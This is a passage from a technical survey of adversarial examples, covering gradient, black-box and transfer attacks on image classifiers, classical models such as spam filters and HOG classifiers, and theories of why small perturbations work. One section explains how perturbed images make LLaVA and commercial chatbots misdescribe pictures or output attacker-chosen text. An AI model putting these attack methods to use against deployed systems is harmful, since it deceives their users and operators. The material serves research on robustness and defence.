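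DeepFool treats a deep network as linear around the current image and moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation. It repeats this until the label changes, and enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure that the image crosses the boundary. The attacker needs full access to the network. On ImageNet, the average change was 0.27% of the image's L2 length for CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet was more accurate on clean images but less robust to this attack. For a version of LeNet on MNIST, the average change was 20%.

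On GoogLeNet, FGSM needed changes about 25 times larger in L2 norm than DeepFool's, but the comparison is unfair because FGSM is not designed to minimise that norm. FGSM also used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The 2013 method is a fairer comparison because, like DeepFool, it is designed to minimise the L2 norm. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's changes were 4% to 23% smaller than that method's, and DeepFool was at least 30 times faster.

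Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the structure of the 2013 problem but replaced the loss with a better function. Their best-known version uses the raw class scores, before the softmax:

g = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, 0).

This function is positive while another class scores higher than *t* and becomes zero once *t* ties for the highest score. After that, making the network more confident in *t* does not lower the function, so the search mainly reduces the size of the change.

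Carlini and Wagner built attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. The attacks need the network's parameters, and they produced the chosen wrong label for 100% of images, even on networks with a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The attacks did not limit the size of the change, and a large enough change can turn any image into another, so the size of the change matters more than the success rate. In the paper's most extreme example, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a difference of one grey level, made the ImageNet network Inception v3 mislabel photographs.

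### One change for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new change for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change that would alter the labels of most pictures. Their program goes through a set of training images, adding the current change to each. If the label stays the same, the program uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to the current change and trims the result to stay within the size limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until the change alters the labels of enough images.

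"Universal adversarial perturbations" describes a method for finding a single change that alters a network's labels for most images when added to them. Using 10,000 training images and an L∞ budget of 10 grey levels, the method found a change for each of six networks that altered the labels of 78% to 94% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. Computing the change requires full access to the network, but using it requires only adding it to a picture. With 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the change still altered over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The method can also find several quite different changes for the same network.

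These rates count any change of label, including a wrong label becoming right, so they somewhat overstate new errors. A change that has to work on every picture must also be larger than one made for a single picture. The team's L2 version, which altered 82% of GoogLeNet's labels, was limited to about 4% of an average image's L2 norm, some 20 times what DeepFool needed for one picture.

GoogLeNet assigned most of the altered images to a few dominant classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images, which makes them easy to reach from many different images.

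### Attacks that use only the outputs

Someone attacking a model over the internet may be able to submit images and read the model's answers without seeing its parameters. If the answers include class scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. In the three-pixel example, raising the first pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 raises *s* from 0.45 to 0.49, so the slope is 4. But estimating one gradient this way for a 224 by 224 color photograph would take 150,528 such queries, so practical attacks use methods that need fewer.

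The Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2019, recolours a randomly placed square within the perturbation limit, keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead, and repeats the process. It does not estimate gradients. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, and up to 10,000 queries per image, it failed on at most 0.3% of the images for three ImageNet networks and needed fewer than 200 queries on average. Hiding a network's parameters therefore gives little protection if the attacker can see its scores and submit enough queries.

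In 2017, Jiawei Su and colleagues also used class probabilities to search for single-pixel changes that would fool a classifier. Their program kept a population of candidate changes, each with a position and a colour, and generated new candidates from the most successful ones. It found a change that produced at least one wrong label for 68% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 16% of ImageNet photographs. The pixel could take any colour, so the L∞ distance was often large, and on a 32 by 32 picture the altered pixel is usually visible as a dot.

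In 2017 Brendel, Bethge and Jonas Rauber published an attack that works when the model returns only a label. It starts from an image the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original picture in small steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. The attack therefore always ends with a misclassified image, and its success depends on how close that image gets to the original within the available queries.

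### Transfer between architectures

A transfer attack needs no access to the target network, not even to its outputs. The attacker uses another network, called the surrogate, to compute the change to an image, then tries the changed image on the target. Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred such methods under the same conditions. The table gives the share of images each network misclassified after an attack computed on ResNet-50. The attack's budget was 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. VGG-16 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks, and ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

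| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Taking ten attack steps instead of one is far more effective on ResNet-50 but less effective on every other network. The repeated steps apparently fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks do not share. The rates count every wrong label, including errors the network would have made without the attack, so the 7.5% for ViT may mean that the attack barely transferred.

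The more successful methods avoid fitting the surrogate too closely. Momentum adds earlier gradients to the current one, so each step follows a direction that has been harmful over several steps. MEF searches for changes that remain harmful if the pixels move slightly further. OPS calculates gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. The OPS results indicate that convolutional networks and transformers share most of their weaknesses, at least at this large budget, even though attacks made on a convolutional network with simple methods hardly affect a transformer.

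Attacks that use ViT as the surrogate also transfer to ResNet-50. Ten such attacks made it misclassify 25% to 77% of images, depending on the method. Using several surrogates at once also improves transfer. The momentum attack's success rate on ViT rose from 14.5% with one convolutional surrogate to 32.2% with four.

Making another network produce a particular wrong label is harder than making it produce any wrong label. L2T, which learns how to transform the image before each step, made ViT err on 63.2% of images with ten steps, but produced the chosen label on only 41.5% even with 300 steps.

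Wang and colleagues warn that published rates are often not comparable. Several recent methods did worse than a 2021 method that their creators had left out of their comparisons. Some studies also test images with unrounded pixel values, although an attacker would normally have to save the image as a file, which rounds the values. The best methods compute many gradients at every step, so some of their advantage comes from using more computing power.

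### Vision transformers

Transformers replace most of the convolution with attention, which might have removed the sensitivity if convolution had caused it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) tested convolutional networks and transformers on ImageNet, using PGD with only five steps.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
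|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.28% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.10% | 9.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.00% | 5.12% |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.83% | 6.30% |

The transformers, like the residual networks, lost almost all their accuracy. The differences among the last three networks are too small to rank them, especially as more steps would probably lower all three figures. ResNet-50's lead over ResNet-18 may come from its training rather than its depth. Wang and colleagues note that newer public versions of residual networks, trained with more heavily altered images, are more robust, and ResNet-50's high clean accuracy suggests that Evans's team used one of these.

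The budget is also uncertain. Evans and colleagues list a default of 2/255, but their measure of image distortion corresponds to an average change of about 3 grey levels, which is impossible if no pixel value changed by more than 2. The real budget was therefore probably somewhat larger, though still small.

The study mainly claims that attacks work better on pictures that have already been JPEG-compressed. On ImageNet, its listed settings give the attacks on compressed pictures a larger perturbation budget and twice as many steps, so that comparison cannot show whether compression itself makes the attacks more effective. With equal budgets of 0.04 on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, one FGSM step left a network with 22.8% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 19.5% on compressed ones. The effect may be real, but it is much smaller than it appears on ImageNet.

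### CLIP and models that answer in words

Training on more varied data, such as the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures used for CLIP and similar encoders, may make a network less sensitive to perturbations. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered the test pictures with coloured noise, geometric patterns, pasted objects, blur and changes of style. On average, ordinary label-trained models misclassified 34.3% of the pictures they had classified correctly before the changes, and models trained like CLIP misclassified 27.9%. The best model, DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, misclassified 10.3%.

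Ten times more training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 points lower. Even this small gain may not come from the data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. More importantly, the changes were often plainly visible and had not been optimized against the model under attack. The results therefore concern resistance to varied disturbances, and a model can have good resistance of this kind yet fail completely under a small change designed for it.

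CLIP appears to be such a model. In 2024 Christian Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a large version of it, using its parameters and perturbations of at most 2/255. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 75% to zero, so training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures had given it no measurable robustness to this attack.

They also attacked LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures by passing the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. The attack raises a loss that measures how unlikely the correct answer's words are, using gradients backpropagated through the language model and the encoder to the pixels. With the same budget, LLaVA's accuracy on a standard set of questions about photographs fell from about 75% to about 3%. Unlike a classifier, which can return only labels from its list, a model like LLaVA can be made to return any text the attacker wants.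 To do this, the attacker chooses a sentence and lowers the loss for its words instead. With a budget of 4/255, this made LLaVA produce the chosen sentence for every picture they tried.

Companies keep the parameters of their commercial models secret, so outside researchers mostly test these models with transfer attacks. In 2023 Yinpeng Dong and colleagues used open models to alter pictures within a budget of 16/255. Three commercial chatbots misdescribed 22%, 26% and 86% of them. In March 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against several newer commercial models with the same budget. Their test was also stricter, since the description had to match a different picture chosen in advance. An AI model judged the matches, so the exact rate depends on how strict the criteria for a match were.

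Li and colleagues altered each picture so that its features resembled those of the chosen picture in several CLIP-type encoders at once. The attack often worked on the commercial models, which suggests that they computed similar features even though they came from different companies.

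## Attack experiments on classical classifiers

Researchers had been fooling shallow classifiers for almost a decade before Szegedy's team reported the weakness in deep networks. The early work mostly concerned spam and malware, whose senders have a motive to cause errors. Later experiments on images measured different things, since some attacked the classical classifier directly and others transferred attacks from a deep network. In either case, a poor result may come partly from a classifier that was already inaccurate on unaltered images.

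### Spam filters

A naive Bayes spam filter gives each word a score, the logarithm of how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks a message if the total is above a threshold. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out the smallest change a spammer could make to get a message past such a filter. If a message is 5 points over the threshold and the most innocent-looking words each subtract 1.5, adding four of them gets it through.

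The filter originally missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. Replacing words with synonyms raised the misses to 408. The team then built a filter that accounts for the possibility that a message is disguised spam, which missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms. They gave this filter the spammer's exact costs and strategy, so it would probably do worse against a real spammer. They also assumed that the spammer knew everything about the original filter. Lowd and Meek called this assumption "unrealistic" in *Adversarial Learning* and instead studied how a spammer could reverse-engineer a linear filter.

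Naive Bayes is a linear classifier on features that people chose, so this kind of failure does not require depth or learned features. However, twenty extra words in a spam message are easy to see. The spammer only needs the message to still advertise the product, whereas attacks on images usually have to go unnoticed.

### Hiding pictures from a SIFT search

Some copyright-enforcement systems use SIFT to find copies of a picture in a large collection. In 2009, Chao-Yung Hsu and colleagues proposed hiding a copy from these systems by erasing its keypoints, the distinctive points that SIFT describes. A keypoint has to stand out from its neighbours, so they altered the pixels around each one until a neighbouring point tied with it.

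In *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT*, Do, Kijak and colleagues (2010) tested keypoint-removal attacks on a working image search system with 100,000 photographs. They attacked 1,000 of the photographs at seven strengths, and the system still found the original every time. At the highest strength, the attack deleted an average of 871 of a picture's 1,034 keypoints but accidentally created 605 new ones. The new keypoints were usually close to the old ones and had similar descriptors, so they still matched. The changes were fairly large, averaging roughly 6 grey levels per pixel, and were concentrated around the keypoints.

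The same group then designed a better attack. *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* describes how removing keypoints while forging new ones successfully hid pictures in a collection of 100,000. SIFT's apparent resistance had come from a flaw in the first attack. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, Tatu and colleagues found that adding designed noise could also make the SIFT features of any two images nearly identical.

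### Support vector machines

Most early attacks worked only on linear classifiers and a few other simple types. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used the gradient to attack any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input, including support vector machines with curved boundaries. It appeared a few months before the first report of such attacks on deep networks, which used much the same idea.

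Their image example attacked a linear support vector machine trained on 100 handwritten 3s and 7s. The attack changed one 3 in small steps, by at most 5,000 grey levels in total across its 784 pixels, or an average of 6.4 per pixel. The classifier soon labelled it a 7, although the altered digit only weakly resembled one. The example used a single digit, so it gives no success rate.

The main experiment used a detector of malicious PDF files, which counted occurrences of about 100 keywords in each file. Deleting content might break a file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions nearly always evaded a linear support vector machine. A support vector machine with curved boundaries was harder to evade, and small neural networks seemed much more robust than either.

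The networks seemed harder to evade mostly because of a weakness in the attack. Their scores were almost flat for most malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack succeeded on the networks much more often. An attacker who did not know the detector could train a substitute on 100 files and do nearly as well as an attacker who knew it.

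### Linear models on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues tested logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability, on telling 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary digits. After FGSM changed each pixel by up to 64 grey levels (ε = 0.25), it misclassified 99% of them. For a linear classifier, FGSM's single step is the most harmful change possible within a given L∞ limit.

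With the same perturbation budget, a linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed images, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network described earlier. The linear classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 79.3%, compared with 97.6% for the network. The network was probably less robust than this comparison suggests, because stronger attacks on it exist.

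Comparing classifiers by the smallest change that causes an error is fairer. In their 2013 experiments, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average change of 0.062 to fool a linear classifier on MNIST and 0.058 to fool a network with two hidden layers. The two were about equally sensitive, although the network made far fewer errors on ordinary digits. Stronger regularisation, which keeps the weights small, made the linear classifier harder to fool but less accurate.

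Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a shallow radial basis function network, which scores an image by its distance from stored templates. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but with low confidence. So shallow models differ considerably in how easy they are to fool, and linear ones are particularly vulnerable.

### Nearest neighbours and trees

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful gradient, but geometry gives a direct attack. Suppose the closest training image of the correct class is *a*, and an image of another class is *b*. The smallest L2 change that brings the picture *x* as close to *b* as to *a* is

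(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).

If *x* is 6 units from *a* and 7 from *b*, and *a* and *b* are 8 apart, the change is (49 − 36)/16, or about 0.81. Other training images of the correct class may still be closer than *b*, and the attacker then needs a larger change. More training images of the correct class around *x* therefore make the classifier harder to fool.

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so an attacker can look for a nearby branch with a different label and change only the features that lead there. In 2016, Alex Kantchelian and colleagues extended this idea to ensembles of trees, using an optimisation program to find the smallest change that alters the vote. Averaging many trees improves accuracy, but they found that random forests and boosted trees were still extremely easy to fool on handwritten digits.

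### Transfer among model types

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained a deep network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST. They could tune their attacks to fool each type of model on nearly every digit. Then they tested whether digits altered to fool one model also fooled the others.

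The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The tree was the most vulnerable of the five models, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on which model the attack targeted. The deep network was the most resilient, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. When all five models voted, they still misclassified 44.14% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression.

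These rates do not give a clean ranking. Most of the attacks could change each pixel by up to 64 grey levels, which is clearly visible on a digit and could push many pixels across a tree's thresholds even without careful design. The attack on the tree itself could not be scaled to match, and its changes were only about a tenth as large. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only deep networks are fragile.

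The team also attacked models that Amazon and Google had trained automatically on MNIST digits the researchers uploaded. They sent 800 queries to each service, trained a logistic regression model to imitate the answers, and altered digits to fool this model. The altered digits fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's model turned out to be logistic regression too, so its high rate is unsurprising.

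### Four grey levels in a nearly flat HOG cell

All of these digit classifiers worked on raw pixels. HOG counts edge directions over a whole cell, which discards fine detail and might make a classifier less sensitive to small perturbations. But many cells in a photograph contain almost no edges, and in those cells the counts depend on very small differences.

In a cell of 8 by 8 pixels whose brightness rises by one grey level per pixel from left to right, as in a patch of clear sky, each pixel's right neighbour is 2 levels brighter than its left one. Brightness doesn't change vertically, so every gradient is (2, 0), and the 64 pixels add 64 × 2 = 128 to the bin for 0–20°.

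The attacker brightens two rows by 4 levels, darkens the next two by 4, and repeats this down the image. The pixels above and below any point then differ by 8, so every gradient becomes (2, 8) or (2, −8), with length √68 ≈ 8.2 and direction 76° or 104°. Each of those two bins receives 32 × √68 ≈ 264 votes, and the original bin receives none.

HOG next divides the histogram by the length of its block's vector. If the cell forms a block by itself, its faint gradients then get as much weight as a strong edge would. They get less weight if the block also includes a cell crossed by a sharp vertical edge of 100 grey levels, which contributes 1,600 votes. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the attack leaves the other cells' histograms unchanged and that the rest of the block is blank.

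| Bin in the flat cell | Votes | Block of one cell | Block with a strong edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20° | 128 → 0 | 1.00 → 0 | 0.08 → 0 |
| 60–80° | 0 → 264 | 0 → 0.71 | 0 → 0.16 |
| 100–120° | 0 → 264 | 0 → 0.71 | 0 → 0.16 |

With a one-cell block, the new histogram is 1.41 units from the old one, the greatest distance possible between two normalised histograms. The distance falls to 0.24 when the block includes the strong edge. Larger blocks should therefore make HOG more robust if they include something with high contrast.

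Random changes can also disrupt the gradients. If every pixel moves up or down by 4 levels at random, about three in four pixels gain a gradient of at least 8, much larger than the original gradient of 2. An attacker can still do more harm than noise by choosing patterns that imitate a particular class, so an experiment on HOG needs a test with random noise to separate the two effects.

### From VGG16 to HOG classifiers

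In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (January 2026), Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues tested whether attacks on a deep network transfer to classifiers that use HOG. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and altered them with FGSM and ten-step PGD to fool VGG16, a convolutional network. They then gave the altered pictures to four classical classifiers and a small neural network, all using HOG, and to AlexNet, which used pixels, for comparison. The table gives the results at an attack budget of 4/255 for the most accurate of their eight HOG settings, which used blocks of three by three cells.

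| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Relative drop under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours on HOG | 71.6% | 59.7% | 65.2% | 16.6% |
| Linear support vector machine on HOG | 49.7% | 36.1% | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| Small neural network on HOG | 64.8% | 45.2% | 53.2% | 30.3% |
| Kernel support vector machine on HOG | 86.2% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 30.7% |
| Decision tree on HOG | 41.2% | 20.2% | 24.7% | 51.0% |
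| AlexNet on pixels | 90% | 77% | 83% | 14.4% |

The relative drop is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes. By this measure, every HOG classifier did worse than AlexNet. At a budget of 4/255, the classical classifiers' drops ranged from 16.6% to 59.1%. Block size mattered most, as expected from the flat cell. Under FGSM, the kernel support vector machine's accuracy was 31.0% with one-cell blocks, 47.7% with two-by-two blocks and 59.8% with three-by-three blocks. Doubling the budget to 8/255 lowered the one-cell accuracy to 13.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

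Hsain and colleagues conclude that designed features provide no inherent protection, and that the vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification. The first conclusion is plausible, but the experiment has a serious flaw. The team fitted each classifier to the full set of clean pictures, then measured its accuracy on those same pictures and on altered copies. They had also run cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the pictures and tests on the rest. The cross-validation results for the setting with one-cell blocks are very different.

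| Classifier on HOG | Clean pictures used for fitting | Clean pictures held out | FGSM copies of the pictures used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 26.9% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 42.0% | 41.3% | 27.4% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 74.3% | 33.4% | 31.0% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the three closest training images. Each clean picture was in the training set, so it counts as one of its own three neighbours, and altering it can weaken that match. The classifier was still more accurate under attack than on new, unaltered pictures, so its drop in accuracy may largely reflect the loss of this advantage. The same may be true of the kernel support vector machine, whose accuracy under attack was only 2.4 points below its accuracy on held-out clean pictures.

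The linear support vector machine gives the most trustworthy figure because it did about equally well on training and held-out pictures. It lost 14.6 points, or 34.8% of its accuracy, on the altered pictures, which is decent evidence that they harm a HOG classifier. However, the team did not test random noise of the same size, so the loss may not depend on the changes being designed to fool VGG16.

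FGSM did more harm than PGD in all 40 combinations of HOG setting and classifier. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD fits its changes to details of VGG16 that HOG does not preserve. A simpler possible explanation is that FGSM disturbs the edge counts more because it changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, whereas PGD can change many pixels by less. The pattern is not limited to HOG, since AlexNet also did worse under FGSM, and Wang's team found that a one-step attack transferred better than a ten-step attack from ResNet-50 to every other network they tested.

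The comparison with AlexNet is weak in other ways too. AlexNet's 90% is its accuracy on its training pictures, and its test accuracy was 84%. Nearest neighbours had a larger relative drop than AlexNet but lost fewer points, 11.9 against 13, because it started lower. Each experiment was also run only once, on one dataset and with one surrogate network. Two of the HOG settings differed only in the attack budget, so their clean pictures were identical, yet the small neural network's accuracy on those pictures was 48.5% in one setting and 42.0% in the other. With that much variation between runs, the gap between relative drops of 16.6% and 14.4% is little evidence of a real difference.

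The reported size of the changes is also puzzling. The team cites an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered pictures at 8/255 as evidence that the changes were hard to see. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. For a picture with a typical (root-mean-square) brightness of 128, changing every pixel by 8 levels cannot lower the similarity below about 0.998. Lowering it to 0.83 would take a change of at least 71 levels. Either the changes were far larger than stated, or the team calculated the similarity on something other than the raw pictures. The second seems more likely, because AlexNet would be unlikely to keep most of its accuracy after changes that large.

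### Direct attacks on HOG and reports of protection

Transfer attacks never use the HOG classifier's own gradient, so they probably underestimate how vulnerable it is to an attacker who does. Hsain and colleagues mention a study in which Mohammed and colleagues directly attacked HOG-based classifiers for orthopaedic disease and found them substantially vulnerable. But none of these studies directly attacked both a Fisher vector classifier and a deep network on the same photographs with the same budget. That experiment would best show whether the features that AlexNet replaced were any safer.

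Some researchers do report that hand-engineered features protect against attacks. Siddique and colleagues built a system that uses HOG and SIFT to examine both the parts of an object and its overall shape. They call it lateralized because it imitates how the brain's two halves divide work. On pictures of cats and dogs altered by strong FGSM attacks, it scored 81.06%, compared with 70.38% for a VGG network. Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2023) tested a later version on 200 kinds of bird in *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks*. It beat several deep learning systems by 1.36% to 49.22% on adversarial images.

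The lateralized system had also beaten its rivals by 19.05% to 41.02% on ordinary bird pictures, so much of its lead under attack may come from being more accurate to begin with. If the rivals were the same in both tests, at least one nearly matched it under attack, so the lateralized system lost more accuracy than that rival did. FGSM and its iterative version also follow the gradient of a network, so resisting them is weak evidence that the lateralized system would resist an attack designed for the whole system.

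Lal and colleagues reported 99.9% accuracy on altered retinal scans with a system that combined HOG with two other kinds of designed feature and features from a deep network. The system also used adversarial training, in which it learns from altered images. There is no version without HOG for comparison, so it is unknown whether HOG contributed to that accuracy.

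## Mathematical arguments about why small changes work

Small changes fool linear models, support vector machines and decision trees as well as deep networks, so depth alone cannot be the cause. Researchers have proposed several mathematical explanations, some of which apply to any classifier. Each rests on assumptions about the images, the model or the training, and real photographs do not always meet them.

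### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy's team guessed in 2013 that deep networks are so non-linear that they leave tiny pockets of error all over the space of images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued almost the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear.

A linear classifier's score is w·x + b, so adding δ to the image changes the score by w·δ. Within an L∞ budget of ε, FGSM's change does the most harm, because it makes every term in the sum push the same way. The total change is then

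ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. If each value moves up or down at random instead, most of the terms cancel. When all the weights have size m, the typical change is only εm√n.

For a 224 by 224 photograph, n is 150,528. With weights of size 0.001 and a budget of 4/255, the aligned change moves the score by (4/255) × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 2.4. A random-sign change of the same size moves it by about 0.006, which is 388 times less. In a two-class logistic model, the aligned change can lower the probability of the correct class from 90% to 46%.

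This argument is exact for linear classifiers. It applies to deep networks only to the extent that they behave linearly near an image. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was likely because designers choose components such as ReLUs partly for ease of training, and nearly linear components are easy to train. FGSM succeeds with a single step, which supports their view. So does a control experiment in which they trained maxout networks on digits with random noise added. These networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM digits, about as many as a network trained without noise.

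*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by tracing how a network's output changes as its input moves along a straight line. The output changed slope more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one, so the strict version of the linear explanation is wrong. A looser version could still be true, since a score can change slope many times and fall fairly steadily overall.

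### Boundary tilting

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out a gap in the linear argument. The score of the unaltered image is also a sum over n pixels, so if it grows with n too, adding pixels gives the attacker no relative advantage.

They tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST, enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels. A linear support vector machine had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 40 grey levels per pixel in both cases. But they made the larger digits by interpolation, so the extra pixels carried almost no new information. The linear argument is stronger when each pixel adds weak evidence that the other pixels don't.

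Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier is not vulnerable. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The classifier, a support vector machine, learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and people would then be unsure of the label too.

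Their own explanation starts from the fact that photographs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose an image has two features, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and x₂ is 0 for every real photograph. The rules "cat if x₁ > 0" and "cat if x₁ + 10x₂ > 0" give every photograph the same label. But a cat is 1 unit from the first rule's boundary and only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the second's. An attacker can therefore fool the second rule with a small change to x₂, and the change looks meaningless because x₂ never varies in real photographs.

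The argument also holds when the variation is small but not zero. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the variance is 1 in the main direction and a millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° then changes the label of only 0.2% of the images. Test accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect a tilted boundary. They also found that the boundaries of support vector machines tilted to fit chance patterns in the training set when regularisation was weak, and that strong regularisation prevented this. Their mathematics covers linear classifiers, and although the idea is not specific to these, they did not prove that the boundaries of deep networks tilt in this way.

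### Concentration of measure

Other arguments ignore how the classifier works and consider only the space it divides. For example, suppose 224 by 224 images of pure noise, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, are labelled "bright" if their average is above 0.5. The average of so many random values is very close to 0.5, so a typical noise image is an L2 distance of only about 0.3 from the boundary, while opposite corners of the space are 388 apart. Changing every value by a fifth of a grey level would change its label.

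Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and no other way of dividing the space avoids it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned it into a theorem about classifiers. Let U be the highest density of a class's images anywhere in the space, where 1 means an even spread over all possible images. Suppose that the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the space. Then the share of the class's images that are either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an image with another label is at least

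1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The exponent was misprinted in the original theorem. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the corrected version used here.)

The bright noise images fill half the space evenly, so U is 2. With ε = 1, which is less than one grey level per value, the formula gives 98.6%. The theorem holds for every classifier, including decision trees and people.

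Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a related result for classifiers that make at least a few mistakes. Their data were points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the task was to tell which sphere a point came from. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

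Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million allows only 0.21. Making ten thousand times fewer errors only doubles the distance.

A network that Gilmer's team trained on 50 million such points made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Smaller and larger networks also came close to the theoretical limit, so on this task their vulnerability followed from their error rate rather than their design. The limit does not apply if the error rate is exactly zero. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the two spheres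 almost perfectly even under attack.

### Whether photographs meet the conditions

People can recognise a cat after a change of one grey level per pixel, so Shafahi's theorem appears not to apply to them. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, take this as a sign that photographs do not meet the theorem's conditions. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies a tiny part of the space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. If every class is confined to a small region and these regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, but the proof does not show how to learn it.

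Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes by fitting a box around the images of each class. For photographs of food at 96 by 96 pixels, the average box had a volume of about e^(−2.27n), with n = 27,648. The density U must then be at least e^(2.27n), a number with over 27,000 digits. At that density, the theorem guarantees nothing until the typical change reaches about 217 of the 255 grey levels, whereas real attacks usually need fewer than 3.

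The team had only 500 original photographs per food class and made the rest by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them, so the true classes are probably more spread out. But the theorem could explain real attacks only if the 2.27 in the exponent fell below about 0.0003, and a correction that large seems very unlikely.

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) assumed that a classifier must make some errors and looked for the arrangement of errors that would help an attacker least. On CIFAR-10, they found one that would keep over 93% of images safe from perturbations of up to 8/255, while ordinary networks have a robust accuracy of about zero. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. An error region covering 1% of the digits could be an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit, but for a real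 network with an error rate of 0.7% the distance was 1.3.

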